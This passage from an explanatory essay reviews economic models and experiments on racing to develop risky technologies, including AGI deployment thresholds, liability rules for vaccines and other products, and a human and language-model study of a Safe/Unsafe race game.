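Tan also leaves it unclear when the deployer would have to pay. His formula charges the penalty only if the AGI fails, which happens 20 percent of the time in the example. But in his text, the deployer posts capital in advance and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, a forfeit of 40 would raise the threshold to 62.5, and a forfeit of 200 to 262.5.

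A certified state would forfeit nothing, so the disaster would again cancel out of its decision. Suppose certification required a 95 percent chance of success. A certified state would deploy once the AGI was worth about 10.5, but the planner would wait until it was worth about 21. Like a negligence rule, the forfeit does not delay deployment by states that meet the standard.

Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. He argues that posting smaller sums would still help, especially against disasters that people survive, and he would also give the follower a share of the prize. In Gan's calibration, the contest to win the prize accounts for most of the added danger, which is some reason to look at the prize.

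### What if the rival might hold back?

Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of failure, so the follower is always exposed to the disaster. The shared loss cancels out only if every part of this assumption holds.

Suppose that if one state holds back, the other deploys with probability $q$, and otherwise nobody does. With $S=0$, a state then deploys if the AGI is worth more than

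$$\frac{I+(1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $q$ is 1, this is Tan's preemption threshold. If $q$ is 0.9, the threshold is 15 when $D$ is 100, 37.5 when $D$ is 1,000 and 262.5 when $D$ is 10,000. So even a 10 percent chance that the rival would hold back makes a very large disaster a strong deterrent.

Tan's own analysis of nuclear deterrence gives a threshold that rises with $D$. He assumes there that a state that doesn't strike first survives, with a payoff of zero. At $S=0$ the formula is identical to his survival threshold for AGI, so the contrast he draws between the two cases comes entirely from what he assumes happens to a state that waits.

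Waiting may also make the rival's AGI safer. In Tan's model, the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research, but his thresholds compare leading and following at a single date. If the rival deployed later, with a 90 percent chance of success instead of 80, a state that waited would face an expected harm of 10 rather than 20, and the threshold would double to 25. Tan leaves the best time to deploy as a question for later research.

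But if a state thinks its rival is less safe, the possible disaster gives it a reason to hurry. Suppose a state puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 75. Deploying first reduces the harm it expects to suffer by 5, and its threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If $D$ doubled to 200, the threshold would fall to zero. Tan calls this effect the "saviour premium", and it could make the people most worried about a disaster the quickest to deploy. He finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

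He also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new rules such as liability. A warning shot raises people's estimates of $D$, but $D$ cancels out. After a visible accident, though, each state might also believe that the other had become more cautious. That would lower $q$, so the higher estimate of $D$ would matter.

In Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma model, published by the RAND Corporation, the shared cost cancels in one situation and deters in another. The country that develops AGI first gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost $c$. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability $x$, which is less than one half. With $A=100$, $B=20$, $x=0.25$ and $c=50$, a country expects:

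| Own choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | −10 |
| Accelerate | 30 | 10 |

If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected winnings by $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, or 20, but also triggers the shared cost of 50, so staying at the baseline is better. If the rival accelerates, both countries pay the 50 whatever the country does, so accelerating is better by 20. This holds however large the cost is, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium if the cost $c$ is above 20.

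Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing before a race begins. In his model the race is already under way, and each country treats its rival's acceleration as given. This assumption corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, where the two models give the same result. The models differ on whether a country can still influence its rival, and it may be possible to stop a race even after it has started.

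Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the returns from AI before then are the same at either speed, and if one country accelerates, both do so from the next round on. A country that accelerates first then gets a head start for only one round, which is worth a tenth of 20, or 2, but it makes the shared loss certain. Mutual restraint now holds if the shared loss, $c$, is above 2. This threshold rises back toward 20 as the chance that AGI arrives in the next round approaches certainty, so restraint is harder to maintain near the end.

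### The most reckless competitor

In Polborn's model, the loosest restrictions set the risk for everyone, so even a player that cares little about winning loosens its restrictions to match its rivals'. The player that cares most about winning therefore determines how much safety is possible.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. The safest equilibrium then has a catastrophe with probability

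$$\left[1+\frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+v/N}{\alpha v}\right]^{-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $v$ is what winning is worth to the keenest of them, as a fraction of what a catastrophe would cost. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how decisive an advantage is. In a contest between two players, one whose technology is 10 percent stronger wins 57 percent of the time if $\alpha$ is 3 and 95 percent of the time if it is 30.

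If two players both value winning at a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe, and $\alpha$ is 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent. If only one of them instead valued winning at half the cost of a catastrophe, the chance would rise to 23 percent. A penalty that deterred the average competitor would be of little use here, because the competitor who most values winning would still determine the risk.

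Adding competitors reduces the danger in this model. With $v$ at 0.1, the formula gives these chances of catastrophe:

| Competitors | $\alpha=3$ | $\alpha=30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Two is the worst number of developers, and Polborn proves that this holds more generally as long as no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. With many rivals, a slightly stronger technology adds less to a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe would harm that player just as much. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, though Polborn notes that players who moved one after another would avoid it.

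Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, written with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. In that paper's model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed rather than safety, and the risk rises. The earlier model leaves out resources and treats restrictions as costless, so an additional competitor doesn't leave anyone with less to spend on safety. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether a new lab brings its own computing power and researchers or takes them from existing labs.

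In the later model, firms also keep racing when AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an ordinary market, a firm that expects to lose money can leave and lose nothing more. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm can't escape a catastrophe by leaving the race, so it may as well stay and hope to win. Tan's states deploy in the suicide region for the same reason. But in the later model, if a firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

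### When competitors can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* opens with this exchange, which suggests that the labs are in a coordination game. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint and might give the same answers.

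In that model, a firm that stops can't restart. At some point the growing risk of disaster outweighs the added profit from continuing, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and then stop too. Stopping therefore doesn't let the rival win the race, and the danger no longer cancels out when the firm compares stopping with continuing.

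Firms stop earlier when the current risk of disaster is higher. In one example, advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 when the two firms are level, and the risk grows exponentially over time. If the risk starts at 0.2 per unit of time, the firms stop within 3.5 units. If it starts at 0.4, they stop within 1.7, and if it starts at 0.8, they never begin.

This requires each firm to notice that the other has stopped. In another example, a disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the firms keep going. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to reach the rival. If the technology were twice as dangerous, that threshold would rise to 35 units. Danger helps here too, because it makes racing forever less attractive than stopping and taking a chance on the rival's response.

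In some cases, trust matters more than how fast news arrives. Suppose news takes two units of time on average and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm's trust is the chance it assigns to its rival being reasonable. With the same numbers, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium if trust is below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. Above 17 percent, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. Tan's rival, which deploys no matter what the other state does, is the case of zero trust.

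Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm when trust is low. A firm that expects this news soon is tempted to keep going until it arrives, and if both firms do this, neither stops first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down and speed up again, Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger can make a leader slow down even if its rival never will. Only the leader's technology creates the danger, and the follower needs time to catch up. If the leader keeps its technology from getting ahead of safety research for a while, it gets a period without risk, which can be worth more than the part of its lead that it gives up. In Tan's and Polborn's models, by contrast, one competitor holding back alone does not change the danger.

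Firms may also be able to hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, some time after building it. A firm can then break an understanding to go slowly and build up a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. At high levels, they can do so however long the delay is, but a flat-out race is also always an equilibrium when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, report on unreleased models.

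## What happens when only the winner pays?

In the two-choice game, firms started taking care at much lower levels of harm when only the winner paid for an accident than when both firms split the loss. Kim (2020) found in *Patent Races for COVID-19 Vaccines and Liability Rules* that firms racing under strict liability spend too much on both safety and research. That result holds only if care doesn't slow a firm down, or if the firm can spend money to make up the lost time.

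### A race for a vaccine

In Kim's model, firm $i$ spends $x_i$ on research and $y_i$ on preventing side effects. Its chance of being first is $x_i/(x_1+x_2+a)$, which is Tullock's formula with a constant $a$ added so that both firms may fail. The winner earns $V$. Its vaccine has side effects with probability $1/(y_i+b)$, and they do harm worth $L$, which the winner must pay for in full. Each firm's expected profit is therefore

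$$\pi_i=\frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2+a}\left(V-\frac{L}{y_i+b}\right)-x_i-y_i.$$

Both firms pay for their research and their safety work, whoever wins.

A firm spends on research until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

$$\frac{x_j+a}{(x_1+x_2+a)^2}\left(V-\frac{L}{y_i+b}\right)=1,$$

where $x_j$ is the rival's research. It does the same for safety:

$$\frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2+a}\cdot\frac{L}{(y_i+b)^2}=1.$$

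The first fraction in the safety condition is the firm's chance of winning. Safety work pays off only if the firm gets to sell its vaccine, so a firm that is more likely to win spends more on safety. This is why too much research leads to too much safety, and why a larger prize raises spending on both, which is Kim's first proposition.

Kim assumes that $V$ equals everything the public gains from the vaccine, so society does best when the firms' combined profit is highest. The safety condition stays the same. In the research condition, $a$ replaces $x_j+a$ in the numerator, because the public gains only when research turns a failure by both firms into a success. The missing $x_j$ is the part of a firm's gain that comes from reducing its rival's chance of winning.

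To see how large the two excesses are, take a prize of \$440 million, harm of \$800 million, $a=1$ and $b=4$. A vaccine with no safety work would then have a 25 percent chance of side effects. Solving the conditions gives these results, with money in millions of dollars:

| | Race | Best for two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 100 | 9.5 |
| Safety spending per firm | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Chance that a vaccine arrives | 99.5% | 95.0% |
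| Chance of side effects | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Combined expected profit | 166 | 329 |

Each firm spends ten times too much on research and about 3 percent too much on safety. Each firm's extra research mostly offsets the other's. Together it costs them \$181 million and raises the chance of getting a vaccine by 4.5 percentage points, which is worth about \$18 million. Each firm's chance of winning rises only from 47.5 to 49.8 percent, so its incentive to spend on safety hardly changes.

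These proportions depend on how hard the vaccine is to find. When $a$ is 100, the race produces a vaccine only 63 percent of the time. Each firm spends 84 on research when 48 would be best, and the chance of side effects is 6.3 percent when 7.2 percent would be best. The excess research is much smaller than before, and the excess safety is larger.

The claim that there is too much research also assumes that the public gains no more than $V$. In the harder race, a research budget of 84 would be exactly right if the vaccine were worth \$766 million to the public, less than twice the prize. In the easier race, the vaccine would have to be worth about \$40 billion to justify the firms' spending, since a vaccine is nearly certain anyway.

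Kim's optimum also has both firms developing vaccines. A planner who could fund a single firm would spend 19 on research and 24 on safety, and the chance of side effects would fall to 3.6 percent. The racing firms spend 32 on safety in total, but they divide it between two vaccines, and the public uses only one. By this comparison, the race makes the vaccine less safe than it should be, even though the firms spend too much on safety.

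### Changing what the winner owes

Kim considers three alternatives to strict liability: negligence, partial liability and full exemption. The same numbers, with one more row for damages of twice the harm, give:

| What the winner pays | Research per firm | Chance of side effects | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the harm | 100 | 5.0% | 166 |
| Nothing if it took due care | 110 | 5.1% | 146 |
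| Half of the harm | 103 | 7.1% | 155 |
| Nothing | 110 | 25% | 19 |
| Twice the harm | 96 | 3.5% | 169 |

The last column is the value of the vaccine minus the harm and all spending, whoever bears them.

Under negligence, with due care set at the best level for two firms, both firms meet the standard and safety is at the right level. But a careful winner keeps the whole 440, instead of the roughly 400 left after expected damages, so the firms race harder. The standard of care leaves out research, just as it leaves out extra miles in Shavell's account of driving.

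Kim assumes that firms are identical, which makes the standard easier to set than it would be in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on whether insurers can make industries safer, points out that a uniform standard distorts how much care firms take when their costs of taking care differ.

Partial liability can also bring safety to the right level. In this example, the winner would have to pay about 95 percent of the harm. But research would stay at 100, and the combined value would fall slightly, from 166.1 to 165.6. Kim shows that, in general, making the winner pay a share of the harm cannot bring both research and safety spending to the right level, whatever the share.

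Full exemption does by far the most harm here. Firms stop spending on safety, and the chance of side effects rises to 25 percent. The model probably exaggerates the harm because it fixes the prize at $V$ however dangerous the vaccine is. Buyers who knew the vaccine had a one-in-four chance of serious side effects would pay less or refuse it.

Among the rules Kim considers, strict liability does best in this example, but it still achieves only half of the possible value. Doubling the damages adds very little. Damages slow research only by reducing the prize, and in this race the reduction is small. Kim therefore favors reducing the prize directly by regulating the vaccine's price.

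### Can a firm buy back the time that care costs?

Kim's formula for the chance of winning doesn't include safety spending, so a firm in Kim's model can double its safety work and finish just as soon. In the earlier two-lab example, by contrast, the safety test slowed a lab down, and both labs skipped it.

A small change to Kim's model helps show where the difference comes from. Suppose that every dollar of safety work slows a firm as much as losing a dollar of research, and the firm can make up for this by spending another dollar on research. Safety then costs both the firm and society twice as much as before, and the race still produces slightly more of it than would be best for society with two firms. The chance of side effects is 7.1 percent, where 7.3 percent would be best. Kim's result can therefore hold even when safety work slows a firm down.

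The result does change if a firm can't buy more speed. Suppose each firm has a fixed staff worth 116, the total each racer spent in the original example, and must divide it between research and safety. Each firm would still put 100 into research and 16 into safety, because one more dollar was already worth the same to it in either use. But the best division is now 41 for research and 75 for safety, which would cut the chance of side effects to 1.3 percent.

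So the same behavior produces slightly too much safety in one case and far too little in the other. In Kim's model, money not spent on wasteful research is saved. When the staff is fixed, people not doing that research would work on safety instead, so the race reduces safety work.

Models of AI races mostly resemble the second case, since they tend to have developers divide limited computing power between safety and performance. Gan lists competitors' underinvestment in safety among the familiar mechanisms in this literature. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the related point that, in industry generally, being first often rewards investment, but firms may put less into safety research if it earns a smaller advantage than other research.

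Real projects probably include both safety work that only costs money and safety work that takes time. A drug company can hire more toxicologists without taking anyone off its research team. But to learn how patients are doing after a year, it has to wait a year, however much it spends.

### Damages above the harm

In the patent race that Baumann and Heine model, haste makes the product more dangerous. Their example is the 1045 copier, which Xerox rushed to develop in the early 1980s to keep up with Japanese competitors. The copier was already in pilot production when Xerox found that a bundle of about 40 wires didn't meet its quality standards. The company redesigned the part quickly, but its automated equipment couldn't install the new version, and replacing the equipment cost more than \$1 million.

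Each firm in their model chooses a pace $h$, its chance of success per unit of time, so a firm working alone takes $1/h$ on average to succeed. A faster pace costs more per unit of progress and raises $x(h)$, the probability that the product harms its buyer. The first firm to succeed sells a product worth $v$ and, if the product harms the buyer, pays damages of $\gamma$ times the harm $d$. If $\gamma$ is 1, damages equal the harm.

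The victims here are customers, who can't see how much the firm hurried. They guess correctly on average, so the price reflects the danger they expect, but they wouldn't pay a firm more for slowing down because they couldn't tell that it had. Liability gives the firm a reason to slow down anyway, although each firm speeds up when its rivals do.

Setting the pace that firms choose equal to the one that is best for society gives the right multiple of damages:

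$$\gamma^*=1+\frac{(n-1)E}{h\,x'(h)\,d},$$

where $n$ is the number of firms and $E$ is the expected profit of each. The numerator is the profit that a firm's rivals stand to lose when it gets ahead. The denominator measures how much expected harm rises with speed.

Suppose the product is worth 100, the harm is 80, and the interest rate is 5 percent a year. Research costs a firm $100h^2$ a year, and the probability of harm is $5h^2$. Two firms that pay for exactly the harm they cause produce the first success after 2.9 years on average, with a 14.5 percent chance of harm. At the best pace for two firms, they would take 5.1 years on average, with a 4.8 percent chance of harm. Damages would have to be about 5.5 times the harm to slow them that much. With three firms, the multiple would be about 9.4.

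Baumann and Heine therefore favor strict liability with punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation. They add that a negligence rule would be hard to apply because courts often can't verify whether a firm put the right amount of effort into research and development.

Higher damages work much better in this model than in Kim's because a firm here reduces the probability that it will have to pay by slowing down. In Kim's model, a firm reduces that probability by spending more on safety, and it can keep racing.

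If speed adds little to the expected harm, the formula's denominator is small and the multiple becomes very large. Damages are then a clumsy way to slow a race that is wasteful for other reasons. Even in the two-firm example, the winner sells its product for about 117 and would owe 438 after an accident, more than it could pay without other assets.

Slower development also has drawbacks. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, model a company that improves the safety of a self-driving car over time and decides when to launch it. Conventional cars are already on the road, but no other company is developing a self-driving one, so there is no race. The company pays a fixed share of the damage from accidents, however careful it was. The model uses figures from the US car market.

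Making the company bear a higher share of accident costs makes its cars safer in the long run, but less safe in the early years. The company launches later and sells fewer cars, so early safety work earns less and some of it is put off. If the company's share is above 29 percent, it never develops the car. Dawid and Muehlheusser find that the short-term losses outweigh the long-term gain in safety, and that strictly liable makers of self-driving cars should bear no more of the cost of accidents than carmakers already do.

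A well-designed negligence rule can do better in this model because it encourages early safety work without reducing safety in the long run. This is a reasonable argument for negligence when one company is developing a technology that will eventually prevent accidents. It applies less to a race, where the public may need a later launch. Kim's results show that negligence can also make the prize more attractive and so intensify the competition for it.

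### Safety and novelty

Besides launching later or spending more on safety, a firm can respond to liability by making a less ambitious product. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation*, study this choice. In their basic model, one firm chooses how novel its product is and how likely it is to be safe. If the product fails, the firm pays a fixed sum $L$, and customers bear a further uncompensated loss.

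A larger $L$ always makes the product safer in this model. Customers want more of a safer product, and improving a product is more profitable when it sells in larger numbers, so novelty tends to rise. But safety can also make novelty more expensive. In the published version, Lin and Zhang give the example of sports cars, which typically cost more to make safer when their performance is higher.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) presents a model in which liability leaves novelty unchanged when the costs of safety and novelty are independent. In response, Lin and Zhang find that safety and novelty both rise in that case because of the additional sales.

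In their worked-out case, developing a product with novelty $g$ and a probability $s$ of being safe costs

$$\tfrac12\alpha g^2+\tfrac12\beta s^2+\sigma g s.$$

The last term measures how much safety and novelty interfere with each other. If $\delta$ is the customer's uncompensated loss from a failure, more liability raises novelty when $\sigma$ is below $\delta/2$ and lowers it when $\sigma$ is above. More liability makes customers better off as long as $\sigma$ is below $\alpha\delta$, the higher of the two thresholds. When $\sigma$ is between the thresholds, customers get a less novel product but gain more from the added safety than they lose in novelty.

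For example, let $\alpha=1$, $\beta=4$ and $\delta=1$, and let the product without any novelty be worth 3 more to its keenest buyer than it costs to make. Doubling $L$ from 0.5 to 1 then has these effects:

| $\sigma$ | Novelty | Chance the product is safe | Customers' gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 to 3.00 | 83% to 100% | 4.01 to 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.84 to 1.75 | 27% to 42% | 2.11 to 2.17 |
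| 1.2 | 1.94 to 1.67 | 4% to 24% | 1.98 to 1.91 |

In the last row, a law meant to protect customers leaves them worse off.

Total welfare, which includes the firm's profit, can fall even when customers' welfare rises, contrary to Lin and Zhang's claim that the two rise or fall together. They say that the firm's profit plus the damages it expects to pay doesn't change with $L$, but this sum falls because a higher $L$ makes the firm spend more on safety than its sales alone would justify. In the middle row, customers gain from the higher liability while total welfare drops from 4.10 to 4.05. The case for raising liability is therefore weaker than they suggest, even when customers benefit.

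In the model, moderate liability works best, and the best level is lower for products whose most useful features are also the hardest to make safe. The model lets a liable firm in a race aim for a less capable product instead of spending more on safety, an option that Kim's model leaves out. But if less capable products win less often, the firm still faces the trade-off between care and its chance of winning.

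Lin and Zhang extend their model to several firms, all of which reach the market. As more firms compete, each sells less and has less reason to invest in novelty or safety. Liability also has less effect on either investment. Making the products more alike reduces both investments at first, but increases them once the products are close substitutes, because a better product then takes more customers from rivals.

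The evidence on competition and safety investment is thin. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes research on pollution control, where the victims are mostly outsiders rather than customers. An early study by Farber and Martin found that industries with fewer, larger firms invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

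## How do people behave when only the winner can lose?

In the models so far, firms work out their best choice from the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do. Pairs of strangers played rival companies in a race where only a winner could suffer a setback. Raising the winner's maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people took that risk.

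### A race that can be better to lose

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took the player one and a half. Each move also earned points at once:

| Own move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe move therefore earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players could expect nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won a prize of 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

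The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A loser kept the points from the rounds, no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe. Separate groups played with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

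When the maximum is 90 percent, this rule can make losing better than winning. Two players who always choose Unsafe will tie. Each earns 18 points over nine rounds and 50 from the prize, but has a one-in-ten chance of keeping these 68 points, so each expects 6.8. Suppose one of them instead starts with a Safe move and then copies the rival's last move. That player gets 0.6 points in the first round and 2 in each of the next eight, and finishes half a step behind. The player wins no prize but faces no setback, and so expects 16.6 points, compared with 11.8 for the winner.

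The next table shows what a player expects against a rival who always chooses Unsafe:

| Strategy | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, then copy the rival | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Safe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Staying just behind beats a tie only if the maximum risk is above about 76 percent, so players who respond to these payoffs should behave very differently at 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and copying the rival after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At 10 and 60 percent, both players choose Unsafe in every round in all the equilibria. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start Safe and copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe.

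Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can win with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move brings a 10 percent chance of a setback but raises the rival's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Even the careful equilibrium at 90 percent is no longer an equilibrium if players can choose when to play Unsafe. Against a copier who starts Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe only in round five, when the race may end before the copier can respond, expects about 61 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

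### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants got a fixed £2 plus a bonus based on their points. The prize of 100 points was worth another £2.

The researchers preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. With samples of this size, the true difference could still be around six percentage points in either direction, but that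 is far smaller than the theory predicts.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, and the differences from the other two groups were significant in simple comparisons. But the groups played at different times and came from different populations. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences were not significant in regressions that account for the players' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other.

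The findings about rivals and race position are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them only after the preregistered predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In another regression, which gives each pair its own average level of Unsafe play, the association was less than half as strong as in the comparable main model and narrowly missed significance. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also chose Unsafe more often later.

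The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappears or reverses. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

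Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but the setback rule could also explain it. A player who is too far behind to win can't suffer a setback, so each Unsafe move earns an extra 1.4 points at no risk. Someone who had given up on the prize would therefore have a good reason to play Unsafe.

The experiment can't show whether people are more careful when only the winner can lose than when both players share the loss, because all the groups played under the same allocation of losses. The payoffs suggest that sharing the loss would give two players who expected each other to choose Unsafe less reason to hold back. If a single setback wiped out both players' earnings, staying just behind would no longer protect a player from the loss. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player would expect only 1.7 points, compared with 6.8 from matching the rival.

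The setback harmed no one outside the race, so the results don't show whether people would take more care if their choices could hurt bystanders. There was also no legal process, in which a real victim has to sue, prove what caused the harm and wait for payment, while the firm can appeal, settle or buy insurance. The setback took effect automatically and never cost more than the winner had earned, whereas in the earlier two-choice game, making the winner pay ruled out mutual haste only if the harm exceeded four times the prize.

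### The same race with AI players

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players. They first checked whether a model could follow the game at all. The model they checked was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and they scored 685 of its answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
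| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could recite the rules but mostly failed at the calculations that would show that losing might bring a higher payoff. A plausible series of moves is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood the game. Qwen was not one of the seven models whose play Pham and colleagues compared with people's, so the check doesn't show how well those seven understood it.

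Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano seldom chose Unsafe at any level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose it every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 72 percent of the time at 60 percent and 54 percent of the time at 90 percent.

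Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every move at 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. In both cases, this matched the better constant strategy for the pair. Two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 points each at 10 percent, slightly more than the 59 from always choosing Safe, but only 6.8 at 90 percent. The model occupied both seats, so it never faced a rival that played differently.

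The models also differed in how they responded to their rivals. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the weight in predicting people's moves and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. Individual people also varied more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while each Claude model stayed almost entirely within two.

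The instructions in the prompt affected AI models much more than the size of the setback affected people. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. If companies delegated such decisions to AI agents, the wording of the instructions could matter more than a penalty on the winner, though a game with a few lines of background is very different from running a company.

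Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time. These races can't isolate the effect of more competitors, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

### When players copy success

Before the experiment, Han and several co-authors had studied similar races using evolutionary models. Players in these models follow simple strategies rather than calculating their best choice. They tend to copy players who earn more, and occasionally one switches strategy at random.

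In the basic model, *To regulate or not*, an Unsafe player moves at speed $s$ and a Safe player at speed 1. Unsafe players lose all their own gains with probability $p$. When the prize is much larger than anything the players earn on the way, two Unsafe players collect it $s$ times as fast as two Safe players but keep it only with probability $1-p$. Unsafe play is therefore better for the pair as long as $s(1-p)$ is greater than 1, or

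$$p<1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

With $s$ at 1.5, this means a risk below 33 percent. Yet Unsafe play continues to spread until the risk reaches

$$p=1-\frac{1}{3s},$$

which is 78 percent. To see where the 3 comes from, suppose half the players are Safe and half Unsafe. A Safe player gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. Between 33 and 78 percent, players end up choosing Unsafe although they would all earn more if everyone were Safe. With five teams in each race, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a single Unsafe team is enough to take the prize from the others.

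In one version of the model, which the experiment did not test, an Unsafe player's setback also destroys the Safe rival's gains. This changes almost nothing in short races, because a Safe player who has lost to an Unsafe one has little left to lose. It matters in long races, where most earnings come from the rounds rather than the prize. With the model's standard payoffs and no monitoring, players who start Safe and copy their rivals do better than Unsafe players once the risk exceeds 25 percent if the setback is personal and 50 percent if it is shared. Personal losses therefore encourage more caution than shared ones, as in the two-choice game.

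Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their own game. With strong imitation, the model predicts about 99 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People played Unsafe less often than this at the two lower risks and far more often at the highest. To get close to the human figures, the researchers had to assume much weaker imitation and more random switching. In that version, a player who meets someone earning 50 more points has only a 62 percent chance of copying them, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random.

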